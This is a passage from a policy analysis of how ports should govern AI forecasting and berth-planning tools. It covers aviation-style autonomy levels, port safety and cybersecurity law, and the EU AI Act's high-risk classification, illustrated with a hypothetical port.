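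The authority a system gets should depend on its record as well as on the task. For example, Incheon's results might justify letting the forecast trigger tug orders for ships close to the lock, but not yet for ships farther out. There is less evidence for the framework itself. Comparing GridOptions with the framework showed what the tool lacked, but did not measure whether operators make better decisions when the framework is followed.

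### The aviation regulator's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed scheme. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, builds on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues and adds the user's authority, the ability to decide without the other party's approval. EASA's guidance covers only aviation, so the port examples in the table are illustrations.

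| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Port example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Arrival or capacity forecast |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full | Recommended berth plan |
| 2A | Acts automatically while the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Planner approves a plan, program instructs cranes |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions fairly independently while the user can still intervene | Partial | Program revises the plan and instructs cranes, planner watches |
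| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can override it when an alert requires | Limited | One person responds to alerts from several terminals |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Program runs a yard with nobody on shift |

EASA (2026) released the latest version, Proposed Issue 03, in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities also lists a Level 0, for software that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision.

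None of this is binding law yet. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. The rulemaking task also covers aerodromes, which are probably aviation's closest equivalent to ports.

Under the 2024 guidance, a system's highest capability determines its AI level, and applicants should assume the higher level when in doubt. Ports could adopt the same rule. A berth program that can instruct cranes would then be assessed as Level 2 rather than as an adviser, even if the planner had approved every move last month.

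However, the levels measure a system's authority, not the harm it could cause. A capacity forecast that leads a ministry to build the wrong quay is at level 1A, below a program that moves one empty container. EASA deals with harm separately, by assigning each part of a system an assurance level based on how critical it is to safety. Its 2024 guidance would initially keep machine learning out of the parts with the highest assurance levels, because experience with it is still too limited.

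EASA's Level 2B is questionable because the user has only partial authority but remains accountable for the operation. EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves the harder question about it to its Level 3 guidance, but a planner who shares decisions with a program at Level 2B may already have to explain a choice she didn't make.

### When advice becomes control

A berth-planning program may be classed as advisory for years, even after planners have come to accept every plan it produces and it is in effect making the decisions.

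EASA's September paper suggests that some AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. If people rely on a tool's output for safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Under the same approach, the treatment of a port's berth-planning program would depend on how planners check and use its plans.

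To find out how far planners rely on the program, a port could set a review trigger, a preset condition under which someone must re-examine the program's authority. For example, if the program recommends 900 changes a month, the terminal could require a review whenever planners depart from its advice fewer than 18 times, or 2 percent. If they departed from it only 10 times, a manager would have to sample the accepted plans and find out what the planner looked at before approving each one. If the planner looked only at the program's own screen, the terminal should treat the program as automatic and apply fixed limits and more testing.

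This only partly answers the objection. A trigger works if someone outside the daily routine reads the count and has time to follow it up, but a terminal that has cut its planning staff may have nobody who can. Managers must also keep the number from becoming a target, because planners who know that 18 departures will avoid a review can easily make 18 trivial changes.

### When the port fills up

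A tool's risk can change while its software stays the same. An arrival forecast that is wrong by two hours may leave a tug idle in a quiet week, but it can delay several ships when the port is full and has no spare berth. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected losses of efficiency, performance and safety to designers who fixed its type and level in advance. A port that classified a tool only once, when it bought the software, would repeat that mistake.

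The usual remedy is to tie authority to operating conditions. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, detect when its input falls outside them, and have alerts and procedures ready for when that happens. This is relatively easy for simple tables of numbers and much harder for images. A berth program mostly uses simple numbers, such as ship lengths, arrival times, crane counts and wind speed.

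At Harnmouth, the program might be allowed to make small changes while the yard is less than 85 percent full and the wind is below 15 metres per second. Separate limits may be too crude because, as EASA notes, the acceptable range for one condition can depend on another. A wind of 12 metres per second might be harmless when the yard is half empty but not when it is nearly full and staff have nowhere to put a container that a crane cannot safely stack.

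The thresholds for removing and restoring the program's authority also need to be well apart. If the program loses authority when the yard is 85 percent full and regains it at 84, it could change mode several times in an hour, and the planner would lose track of who is in charge. The terminal could wait until the yard falls below 75 percent before restoring the program's authority.

More seriously, automatic return to manual control gives people the work when there is the most to do. If the program returns control to the planner because six ships are late, she has to do a job she could not finish by hand in a day, and she may not have practised for months.

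Separating the four functions lets a port reduce the program's authority in stages. The port could first stop the program from instructing cranes, then from choosing a plan, while still using it to gather data and calculate the consequences of the planner's own ideas. Experiments suggest that people adapt better when a system changes who gathers information or carries out actions than when it changes who does the thinking. This is a reason to withdraw crane instructions first and to have planners rehearse choosing plans without the program. If the data are wrong, for example because someone is jamming AIS signals, the port also has to stop using the program's analysis.

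### Who may change the mode in a crisis

Adaptive automation is automation whose level changes during use. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) writes that its designers have to decide which functions it covers and who chooses when to invoke it. A port should make both decisions before a crisis.

More people should be able to reduce the program's authority than to restore it. Anyone on shift could switch it to recommendations only, because a false alarm would just create some extra work. A named manager would have to approve its return to automatic operation, after checking that the reason for the switch no longer applies. The log should record both changes so that an investigator can tell whether the program or a person was in control when a container fell.

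The port also needs a rule for instructions that the program has already sent, because cancelling them all at once could create a second emergency. A crane halfway through a lift should put its load down safely, and a ship already under tow may be safer continuing to its berth.

At Harnmouth, the berth program belongs to the terminal operator, but the harbour master should have full command in an emergency. If she ordered the terminal to stop accepting ships, the program might keep planning for them. The lease should therefore give her the right to order a change of mode, and the two organisations should practise doing so. In Sharma and Pursiainen's terms, she would be the human in command. She would set the aims and limits, such as clearing the tanker berth first, and leave the crane assignments to the terminal.

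### The three decisions under graded authority

The limits below are examples, and each port would have to test its own.

| Decision | Result of an error | Ordinary conditions | Closer human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ordering pilots and tugs | Idle crews or a waiting ship for a few hours | Program places routine orders, harbour master can cancel them | She decides if the forecast and declared times differ by more than 30 minutes, or the cargo is hazardous |
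| B. Assigning berths | Hours or days of delay, or dangerous cargo in the wrong place | Program makes small changes, planner approves any that delay a ship by more than two hours | Planner approves every change once the yard is 85 percent full |
| C. Building a new berth | A half-empty berth or long queues for years | Software only forecasts | Port authority and ministry always decide |

At 2:00 a.m. the tanker meets both conditions for decision A, since its two arrival times differ by 90 minutes and its cargo is probably hazardous. The harbour master decides, as she would under the named-person view. The difference is that the program can order tugs for five other ships if the forecast and their captains agree on when they will arrive, which gives her more time to radio the tanker.

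Decision B delays the small ship by 15 hours, far above the limit, so it needs the planner's approval. Graded authority determines which disputes reach a person, but it does not improve that person's decision.

Decision C shows why the software's authority and the amount of checking should be set separately. The software has the least authority here, since it never chooses or builds anything, but its error would be the hardest to undo. A ministry that relies on a single growth forecast without independent verification should examine that forecast more thoroughly than any berth plan.

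Whoever sets any of these limits has considerable power. If the terminal operator raised the approval threshold from two hours to 20, no one would review the small ship's delay, and the operator would spend less on planners. In aviation, the applicant classifies its own system but must justify the result to EASA. At Harnmouth, the terminal operator would be judging its own software unless the lease gave the port authority the right to inspect the limits, or the law gave a safety regulator that right.

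## The view that port operators should answer under existing infrastructure law

Another view is that whoever must run a port safely and keep it working should answer for its AI tools under the same law as for its cranes. Ports already have boards, safety systems and emergency plans, and they answer to regulators who can inspect and penalise them. In many ports, someone other than the terminal operator may already have the right to inspect the operator's software.

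### Why a new tool need not change who is responsible

Supporters of this view compare an arrival forecast or a berth-planning program to radar. When a port installs radar, somebody must maintain it and know how to read it, which changes how the port's board keeps ships from colliding, but the board is still responsible for doing so.

One advantage is that nobody has to decide what counts as AI. If two ships with incompatible cargoes are berthed side by side, a general duty to run a safe port applies whether the berth plan came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a human planner.

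The duty also falls on people who can change how the port works. A planner who approves a bad plan usually lacks that power, but the board can buy a different program, hire a second planner or stop paying bonuses for crane productivity. If the board has to answer for the result of a bad plan, it has a reason to make these changes before an accident.

Still, a board can owe a duty without understanding the AI tool well enough to meet it. The view therefore depends on whether existing duties cover the harm such a tool can do, and whether anyone can check that boards fulfil them.

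### The duty holder in British ports

The UK government has a safety code specifically for ports, which it introduced in 2000 after the tanker Sea Empress ran aground in 1996. The current version is the Department for Transport's *Ports & Marine Facilities Safety Code* (2025). None of its ten key measures is about a particular technology. Three of them settle most of the question of who answers for safety:

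- **The duty holder** is the person or board accountable for the port's compliance with the code. In a large port this is usually the board or management team, whose members are accountable both individually and together. They can leave daily operations to a harbour master, but they cannot delegate their accountability.
- **The designated person** checks independently whether the port's safety system works and reports directly to the duty holder.
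- **The marine safety management system** is the set of policies, risk assessments and procedures that the port uses to control dangers to ships and to the people around them.

Suppose Harnmouth's harbour master starts ordering pilots based on the AI forecast. The port must review its risk assessments after a substantive change to operations, and this would probably be one. In the review, the port would consider what happens if the forecast is two hours wrong, or if the service fails on a foggy night. It would then write the answers into its procedures, including a fallback such as using the times that captains declare. The designated person would audit the system every year and tell the board about any problems. After an accident, the board couldn't excuse itself by saying that the harbour master had accepted the forecast.

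This procedure works best when the change is easy to notice. Buying a program gives a port an occasion to review its risks, but there is no such occasion when planners gradually stop questioning a program they have used for years. An annual audit could catch this only if the designated person checked how often planners depart from the program's advice, in addition to reviewing the written procedures.

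The code is not mandatory, and failing to comply with it is not an offence, but it can still matter in court. The Department for Transport describes a successful prosecution under general health and safety law after an accident that killed several people. The court treated the organisation's failure to follow fundamental parts of the code as evidence that it had no safe system of work, and imposed a large fine. The code's companion volume, *A guide to good practice on port and marine facilities*, reproduces part of an indictment accusing a port authority of having neither a proper safety management system nor a designated person.

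Ports also have to declare whether they comply with the safety code. In the 2026–2028 round, even a site with a single jetty must show that it has a duty holder, a designated person, a risk assessment and a safety system, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Ports and marine facilities safety code compliance submission*. The agency expects less paperwork from small sites than from large commercial ports. The duty holder must sign the declaration, which makes it harder for a board to claim later that it knew nothing about the safety system.

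A signed declaration does not prove that the arrangements work. The agency also visits some ports for what it calls health checks. *Is the duty holder the key in new ports marine safety code*, an article published by the Scottish chamber of commerce AGCC, quotes findings from these visits. Some ports, especially municipal ones, had not published who their duty holder was, and some could not show that their designated person was independent. Under the code, ports should now publish the duty holder's identity, but the article reports that it was still hard to find for many ports. A shipping line that can't find out who answers for a port's safety will have even more trouble finding out who answers for the port's software.

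The code also covers only the marine side of a port and leaves "dry" issues, such as a crane hitting a truck, to general health and safety law. A berth plan affects both sides, since it determines where a ship lies and how many cranes work on it. A port authority does not answer for the compliance of a separate company's terminal unless the two have agreed that it will. The Department for Transport expects neighbouring organisations to write a bridging document that sets out how their safety systems and emergency plans fit together. At Harnmouth, the document would be a sensible place to record who may switch off the terminal's program and whom they must tell.

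### What EU law requires of port managers

NIS2, a cybersecurity directive (European Union, 2022), places duties on the bodies that manage ports, companies that operate works and equipment inside them, and vessel traffic services, though most small organisations are exempt. Harnmouth's port authority and its terminal operator would probably each have duties, so neither could assume that the other was handling cybersecurity.

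An organisation's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training, so managers cannot leave these duties to the IT department. National law must make it possible to hold the management body liable for failures. The measures must include backups, crisis management and supplier security. Before buying a berth-planning program, for example, a terminal operator should consider the software company's security practices and how the terminal would work if the program stopped working.

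An organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report, including the likely root cause, a month after that. Reporting does not in itself increase the organisation's liability, which should make managers less inclined to hide a problem.

National law must set a maximum fine for "essential" entities, broadly the bigger organisations in the most critical sectors, of at least €10 million or 2 percent of the group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Harnmouth's terminal belonged to a group with a turnover of €3 billion, that maximum would be at least €60 million. If an essential entity ignores a regulator's instructions and then misses a final deadline, the regulator can ask for its chief executive to be temporarily banned from managing it.

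Public bodies may face lighter penalties. The temporary ban does not apply to public administration entities, and each country decides whether to fine them. National rules on the liability of officials also continue to apply. Some port authorities may be too commercial to count as public administration. If a port authority does count, its private tenant could face a much heavier penalty than the authority would for the same failure.

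Some EU countries have not passed the national laws needed to put NIS2 into practice, which were due by October 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission decided to take Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's highest court for failing to pass them, according to The News International's *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules* (2026). Some of Europe's busiest ports are in these countries. ChannelNews reports in *La transposition de NIS 2 entre dans sa phase finale* (2026) that the French National Assembly was due to begin debating its bill on 7 October 2026, about two years after the deadline.

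The rules are also changing. In January 2026 the Commission proposed narrowing the directive's scope while leaving the main risk-management duties largely intact, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*. That October, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for simpler incident reporting, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

A companion law, the European Union's *Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive* (2022), deals with disruption more generally. It applies only to organisations that a government has identified as critical, a status that can also affect how the EU's AI Act treats their software. The directive defines an incident as any event that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so, whether the cause is a flood, a strike or a faulty program. Critical entities must take proportionate measures to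 prevent, resist and recover from such incidents.

These duties begin ten months after a government notifies an organisation that it is critical. For a port notified in August 2026, they would begin in June 2027. In an official communication in July 2026, the European Union (2026) encouraged critical entities to think about keeping their services running as well as protecting their buildings, and to look beyond their direct dependencies. A port's indirect dependencies could include a satellite or data service that its software supplier relies on.

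The United States and Australia also place duties on port operators. The US Coast Guard's maritime cybersecurity rule, published in January 2025 and in effect since that July, requires the owner or operator of a regulated port facility to appoint a cybersecurity officer and prepare a cybersecurity plan. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers critical ports and places its duties on the "responsible entity", which for a port is the port operator. In both countries, the operator keeps these duties when it buys a program from another company.

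### Guidance on AI in operational technology

None of these laws sets out in detail how to run an AI tool safely. The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. Seven other agencies contributed, including those of Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as cranes and lock gates.

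A berth-planning program that sends instructions to cranes is clearly within the scope of this guidance. One that only gives a planner a schedule doesn't control the equipment directly, but the guidance includes recommendations to operators among its examples. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, and adds that organisations may also apply it to statistical models and other automation. A port could therefore use it for an ordinary optimisation program.

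The guidance has four principles.

**Understand AI.** Staff should know how a system can fail, such as when a model's accuracy drifts as conditions change. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check the system's output against other sources. They also want the owner to agree in advance with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier, and any integrator (the company that connects the systems) on who is responsible for what. Suppose the forecast company changes its data format and the berth program begins reading ship lengths in feet instead of metres. Without such an agreement, each company could reasonably assume that another would test the connection.

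The owner should consider whether to use AI at all, compare it with established technology, and set measurable goals. In the guidance's hypothetical example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25 percent. A port could require a new arrival forecast to be more accurate than dividing a ship's distance by its speed.

Senior managers, engineers and security staff should take part in governance, with clear roles so that nobody is confused about who is liable after an accident. Testing should begin away from live equipment. The owner should set thresholds at which the port returns to a system without AI.

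To oversee the AI and let it fail safely, the owner should list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and be able to bypass or replace the system. The logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and ordinary machines, so that if a crane receives two conflicting instructions, an investigator can see which one came from the AI.

Under this last principle, operators should also know what share of a system's warnings are false. Suppose a program checks 1,000 berth assignments, of which 10 are unsafe. It catches 9 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 safe ones, which is about 50. The planner gets about 59 warnings, of which only 9 are correct. Although the program catches 90 percent of the unsafe assignments, the planner may stop reading its warnings after a few weeks because most of them are false.

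The advice on contracts is the most useful part for a port that buys its software. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to ask for:

- full details of the AI features in a product, including where the supplier hosts the models
- notice if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately
- the power to switch AI features on and off under agreed conditions
- a policy on how the supplier may use the port's data
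- the option, if possible, of running the product without a constant internet connection.

A clause requiring notice of faulty advice covers more than ordinary security warnings. If the supplier learned from another port that its program sometimes ignores a closed berth, it would have to tell Harnmouth, even though no hacker was involved. But a small port may lack the bargaining power to get this clause, because a large supplier can refuse to change its standard contract.

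The agencies advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, partly because problems can grow before anyone notices them. They are firmer about large language models, which can produce plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This does not necessarily rule out Park's idea of using a language model to turn staff instructions into planning rules. But if the model wrote a rule about hazardous cargo, a qualified person would have to check and test it before anyone relied on it, because otherwise the model would in effect have made a safety decision.

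The guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer, and the agencies do not report any trial of whether organisations that follow the four principles have fewer accidents. A port authority could still make parts of it binding by writing them into a lease, and a court might treat it as evidence of good practice, as a British court did with the port safety code.

### Where the existing duties stop

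Harnmouth is in no particular country, so the British and EU rules can both serve as a test.

| What goes wrong | UK port safety code | NIS2 | Critical Entities Resilience Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker changes ships' arrival times | Covered if ships or people are at risk | Covered | Covered if it could seriously disrupt the port |
| The program berths two dangerous cargoes together | Covered | Probably not, unless someone tampered with the system | Covered if it could seriously disrupt the port |
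| An ageing model is often two hours wrong | Covered only if it creates a marine risk | Probably not | Covered only if the disruption is serious |
| The program always favours one shipping line | Largely outside it | Not covered | Not covered |
| A port builds a berth because of a poor growth forecast | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The NIS2 column follows from the directive's definition of an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If a hacker makes the forecast two hours wrong, the terminal may have to report it within a day. The same error could arise because ships have changed their routes since the supplier trained the model. The tugs would still be in the wrong place, but the data would be genuine and the system would be working as designed, so the definition probably would not cover it. A lawyer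 could argue that a bad forecast compromises the integrity of the service, but that would stretch a law about security.

The British code refers to more than safety. Harbour authorities should have regard to efficiency and economy, and most have an "open port duty", which means that anyone who pays the charges and meets the conditions may use the port to load and unload goods. This duty would help a shipping line that Harnmouth refused to admit, but probably not the owner of a small ship that the port admitted but kept waiting for 15 hours. The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC doesn't fill this gap, because it explicitly leaves out fairness and bias.

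Supporters can reply that other existing laws also apply. A competition regulator can investigate a terminal that favours one customer, the port authority can enforce its lease, and an audit office can examine a wasteful berth. These powers exist, but their division among several bodies weakens the claim that ports already have a working system for AI. The small ship's owner would have to find the right body and then prove unfair treatment without seeing the program's penalties.

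### Whether regulators can judge the software

A regulator may have the legal power to examine a program but lack staff who understand it. NIS2 gives authorities access to data and documents and lets them order an independent security audit, normally at the audited organisation's expense. But an auditor who is good at finding security holes may not notice that the program's forecasts are poor in fog.

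In December 2024, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the first assessments of AI risks to infrastructure by the agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and transport. None of the assessments fully covered the six activities that the auditors considered necessary. In particular, none fully measured risk by combining how much harm an event could do with how likely it was. The auditors put much of this down to incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security and recommended that the department improve it.

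This finding is fairly serious because an agency that has not compared the risks cannot easily decide which programs to inspect first. But these were early assessments of whole sectors, and the agencies may have improved since. The audit also did not test whether an inspector could find a fault in a particular port's software.

According to the joint guidance, AI decisions can be difficult to trace, which complicates regulatory audits, and existing international AI standards suit office systems better than operational technology. An inspector may therefore have no accepted standard for judging a berth program. She could still ask basic questions, such as how often the forecast was wrong last year and when staff last practised working without it. A board that could not answer them would have failed in its duty, however good the model was.

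### Whether amending the rules would be enough

Defenders of existing law accept that it has gaps but would rather amend it than replace it. The Department for Transport reviews the port safety code every three years and updates the companion guide more often. The department could add that relying on a forecasting or planning program counts as a substantive change to operations, and that the safety system must record the program's errors. Both additions would fit easily into what ports already do.

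In the EU, NIS2 similarly lets the Commission set technical requirements for particular sectors, which could include tests for port software. But these requirements must concern the security of networks and information systems, so the Commission could not use them to require berth plans to be fair.

A lease is more flexible, because the port authority and the terminal operator can agree on almost anything lawful. Harnmouth's lease could require the operator to keep each plan and the penalties behind it, to let the port authority inspect them, and to give a ship's owner a written reason for any delay of more than 12 hours. To add these terms, the authority might have to wait decades for the lease to expire, or offer the operator something in return. If the authority also owns shares in the terminal, it may not want to ask for them.

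Amendments can also come too late. A three-year review is quick for a port but slow for software that its supplier updates every month. Changes that need national legislation can take much longer, as France's delay with NIS2 shows. General duties are useful in the meantime, because they require a board to manage a new risk to ships even if the code does not yet mention it. But boards have no equally general duty to forecast well or share berths fairly.

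### The three decisions at Harnmouth

Existing law is best suited to the ordering of pilots and tugs (decision A). The work is marine, the harbour master is accountable to the port authority, and a mistake with a tanker is a safety matter. The board should make sure that the harbour master has a tested fallback, enough staff and a record of how accurate the forecast has been. If she orders the pilot for the wrong time, investigators can ask whether the board gave her these things. If someone had tampered with the AIS data, the port might also have to report a cyber incident. Regulators are unlikely to take an interest in a forecast that only wastes an hour of a tug crew's time, and they probably don't need to.

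The berth dispute (decision B) raises a safety question and a commercial one, which different bodies would handle. If the program had put the small ship next to a dangerous cargo, the safety rules would apply, and the terminal's managers could not blame the software company for their own failure to check. But the owner's complaint is that his ship waited 15 hours so that a rival's could go first. Since nobody was in danger, the software worked and the port stayed open, he would have to rely on the lease, his contract with the terminal or competition law.

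For the new berth (decision C), the port's safety regulator would check whether ships could use the quay safely, and its cybersecurity regulator would check whether the port had protected the forecasting software. Neither would normally ask why the analysts chose 5 percent growth. If the board and the ministry had to answer for that choice at all, it would be under the rules on public spending, and probably only after the port had built the quay.

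## The view that AI systems and their suppliers need legal duties of their own

A port's board can answer for its software only as far as it can find out how the software behaves. Some people therefore want the law to place duties on companies that build AI systems, including a duty to show that a system works before any port relies on it. Under existing infrastructure law, Harnmouth's terminal operator has to ask its supplier for test results and may not get them. The proposed duties would require the supplier to produce them without being asked.

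### What a buyer cannot find out

An engineer can check a new crane by measuring the steel and lifting a test load, but a port that buys an arrival forecast may get only the forecasts, over the internet. It can't see which voyages the supplier used to train the model, or which tests the model failed. Even a copy of the model might not help, because a harbour master couldn't interpret the very long list of numbers it contains.

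A trial reveals common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a forecast goes badly wrong for one arrival in 2,000, and Harnmouth tries it on 500 arrivals before buying it. The chance that the fault never appears is (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 78 percent. A supplier with 50 customers of the same size could pool 25,000 arrivals and would expect to see the fault 12 or 13 times. It could then correct the model, which its customers usually cannot do.

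A legal duty would also protect ports that are too small to negotiate better terms.

However, good results at 50 other ports do not prove that a forecast will work at Harnmouth, which may have thicker fog or stronger tides. Similarly, a supplier can show that its berth program respects every limit in its settings, but not that the terminal entered the right limits. The port would still have to test the software locally, and its board would keep its existing duties.

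### The EU's three conditions

The AI Act puts its main supplier duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. One way into that class is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, one of which is critical infrastructure. An infrastructure system has to meet three conditions, which a law firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), summarises:

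- The supplier intends it as a safety component, a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.
- It helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- The organisation using it is one that a government has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

The most detailed explanation of these conditions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* (2026). It has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy (2026), but does not appear to have adopted one by October. The final guidelines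 will not be binding. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

In the draft, the European Commission counts an infrastructure system as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. It might do this by detecting a dangerous situation or a worn part, preventing or limiting physical harm, reducing the consequences of an accident, or supervising another safety system. Tools that only inform, organise or optimise do not count, nor do tools that deal only with cybersecurity. Regulators should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

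A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve every output, because the class depends on what the system is for. It also cannot avoid the class by splitting a system into modules that together serve a listed purpose.

The European Commission reads "road traffic" as traffic on surface roads, excluding waterways. A government could therefore identify Harnmouth's port authority as critical without making its arrival forecast high-risk. A port manager could easily expect the opposite after reading the Commission's *AI Act* web page, which gives "transport" as its example of critical infrastructure.

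The draft's examples of high-risk AI include systems that recognise heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides, because they help to prevent a collapse. The European Commission lists this example under road traffic, where the user has to be a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems. If a public road ran along Harnmouth's quay, the road authority's system for monitoring the quay wall might qualify as high-risk, but the terminal operator's own system for monitoring the same wall probably would not.

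The same software can be high-risk at one organisation and not at another, depending on whether the government has identified the organisation as critical. Customers don't have to tell the supplier that they have been identified, so the supplier may not know which of them are critical. The Commission says that a supplier may choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a critical entity buying the system can demand this without explaining why.

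### Harnmouth's tools under the test

| Tool | Safety component? | Listed sector? | Critical entity? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Arrival forecast | Probably not, it gives information | No | Possibly | Not high-risk |
| B. Berth and crane plan | Not under the draft, but arguable if a fault could injure someone | No | Possibly | Not high-risk on this route |
| C. Capacity forecast | No | No | Possibly | Not high-risk |

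All three tools fall outside the listed sectors. Adding ports to the list would probably not make the arrival forecast high-risk, because its function would still not qualify. The nearest comparison in the draft is a system that forecasts imbalances on a power grid. The European Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead grid staff and traders, affect the grid's stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it does not class the system as high-risk because it sees no direct link to potential harm. The link between injury and an arrival forecast that sends tugs to the wrong place seems at least as indirect.

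Some duties still apply to tools outside the high-risk class. Article 4 requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning their understanding of the AI they work with. Providers and deployers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Harnmouth's port authority would have to do something to help the harbour master understand her forecast, but a short course might be enough.

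A tool could also be high-risk under a different part of Annex III, which includes systems that assign work to people based on their behaviour or personal traits. A crane-planning tool that only sets the number of cranes for each ship would not count, but one that assigns difficult lifts to particular drivers because of their past performance probably would, regardless of the sector they work in.

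### Problems with the draft

The EU amended the law after the draft appeared. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and entered into force on 27 July. It confirms that tools used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, are not safety components. It adds that any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless of that exclusion.

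This is difficult to reconcile with the draft. The European Commission applies both tests to products, the system's purpose and the danger if it fails, but for infrastructure it accepts only systems with a protective purpose as safety components. Suppose a gas company uses AI to save energy by adjusting the pressure in its pipes. If a fault could burst a pipe, the system would seem to be a safety component under the amended Act, but the draft treats it as an optimisation tool. The override contains no exception for infrastructure, so the final guidelines will probably have to address such cases.

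A berth program that can place two incompatible cargoes side by side could arguably also count as a safety component. But the override affects only whether the program qualifies by function, and the program would still not qualify by sector.

Some of the draft's examples are also hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags them for a human operator to check, because it then merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A control-room operator might not be able to tell which kind she was using. The European Commission also excludes a tool that warns of an impending outage, partly because the tool cannot act by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own principle that human involvement does not change the classification.

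Another difficulty is that the supplier largely decides a system's purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material. This can discourage useful safety features. For example, if the supplier of a program that schedules pumps for a water company added a warning about dangerous pressure, the program would acquire a safety function and might become high-risk. The supplier could avoid the duties by leaving the warning out and selling the program as a way to save energy. The failure test reduces this incentive because it depends on what happens when the system goes wrong, regardless of how the supplier describes it.

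### Cranes and other machinery

AI in port equipment can also become high-risk separately, through EU product safety law. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or be such a product itself. The product law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is an independent check before sale, though some manufacturers can rely on official standards instead. These rules apply regardless of the port's sector or whether anyone has identified the port as critical.

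A system that stops a crane when somebody walks underneath has a safety function. One that only makes lifts faster does not, but it may still count as a safety component if its failure could be dangerous. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only chooses heating times to suit the household's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a malfunction is a cold house.

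By analogy, a program that only chooses which crane serves the next ship probably would not count. A program that controlled the crane's movements probably would if a fault could swing a container into a truck, unless separate equipment prevented the collision. The Commission's reading also covers software updates, add-ons and remote services, so the program does not have to be inside the crane.

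The high-risk label has a different effect on machinery, however. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that product laws fall into two groups. For toys, radio equipment and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. For cars, aircraft and trains, most of those duties must be introduced through the industry's own law. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from the first group to the second, but the May draft does not reflect this change.

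The Commission must now write AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. A crane manufacturer can therefore expect duties similar to those in the AI Act, but under machinery law. The details will remain uncertain until the Commission adopts the requirements.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Under the Digital Omnibus, they begin on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

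Many systems already in use will remain exempt from the duties for longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a supplier that sells its first quayside monitoring system in November 2027 can sell more copies of the unchanged design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements.

Systems meant for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030, when their providers and deployers must comply. A public road authority and a private road operator could therefore buy identical systems in 2027 and face different rules three years later.

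Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Correcting a label on a screen should not count, but retraining the model on traffic from a different port might. Suppliers that update their software every month will often have to decide whether an update qualifies.

### What high-risk status would add

Suppose the EU did treat Harnmouth's berth program as high-risk. Most of the new duties would fall on the supplier:

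- **Risk management.** It would identify foreseeable dangers, such as a wrong cargo code, and test and reduce them throughout the program's life.
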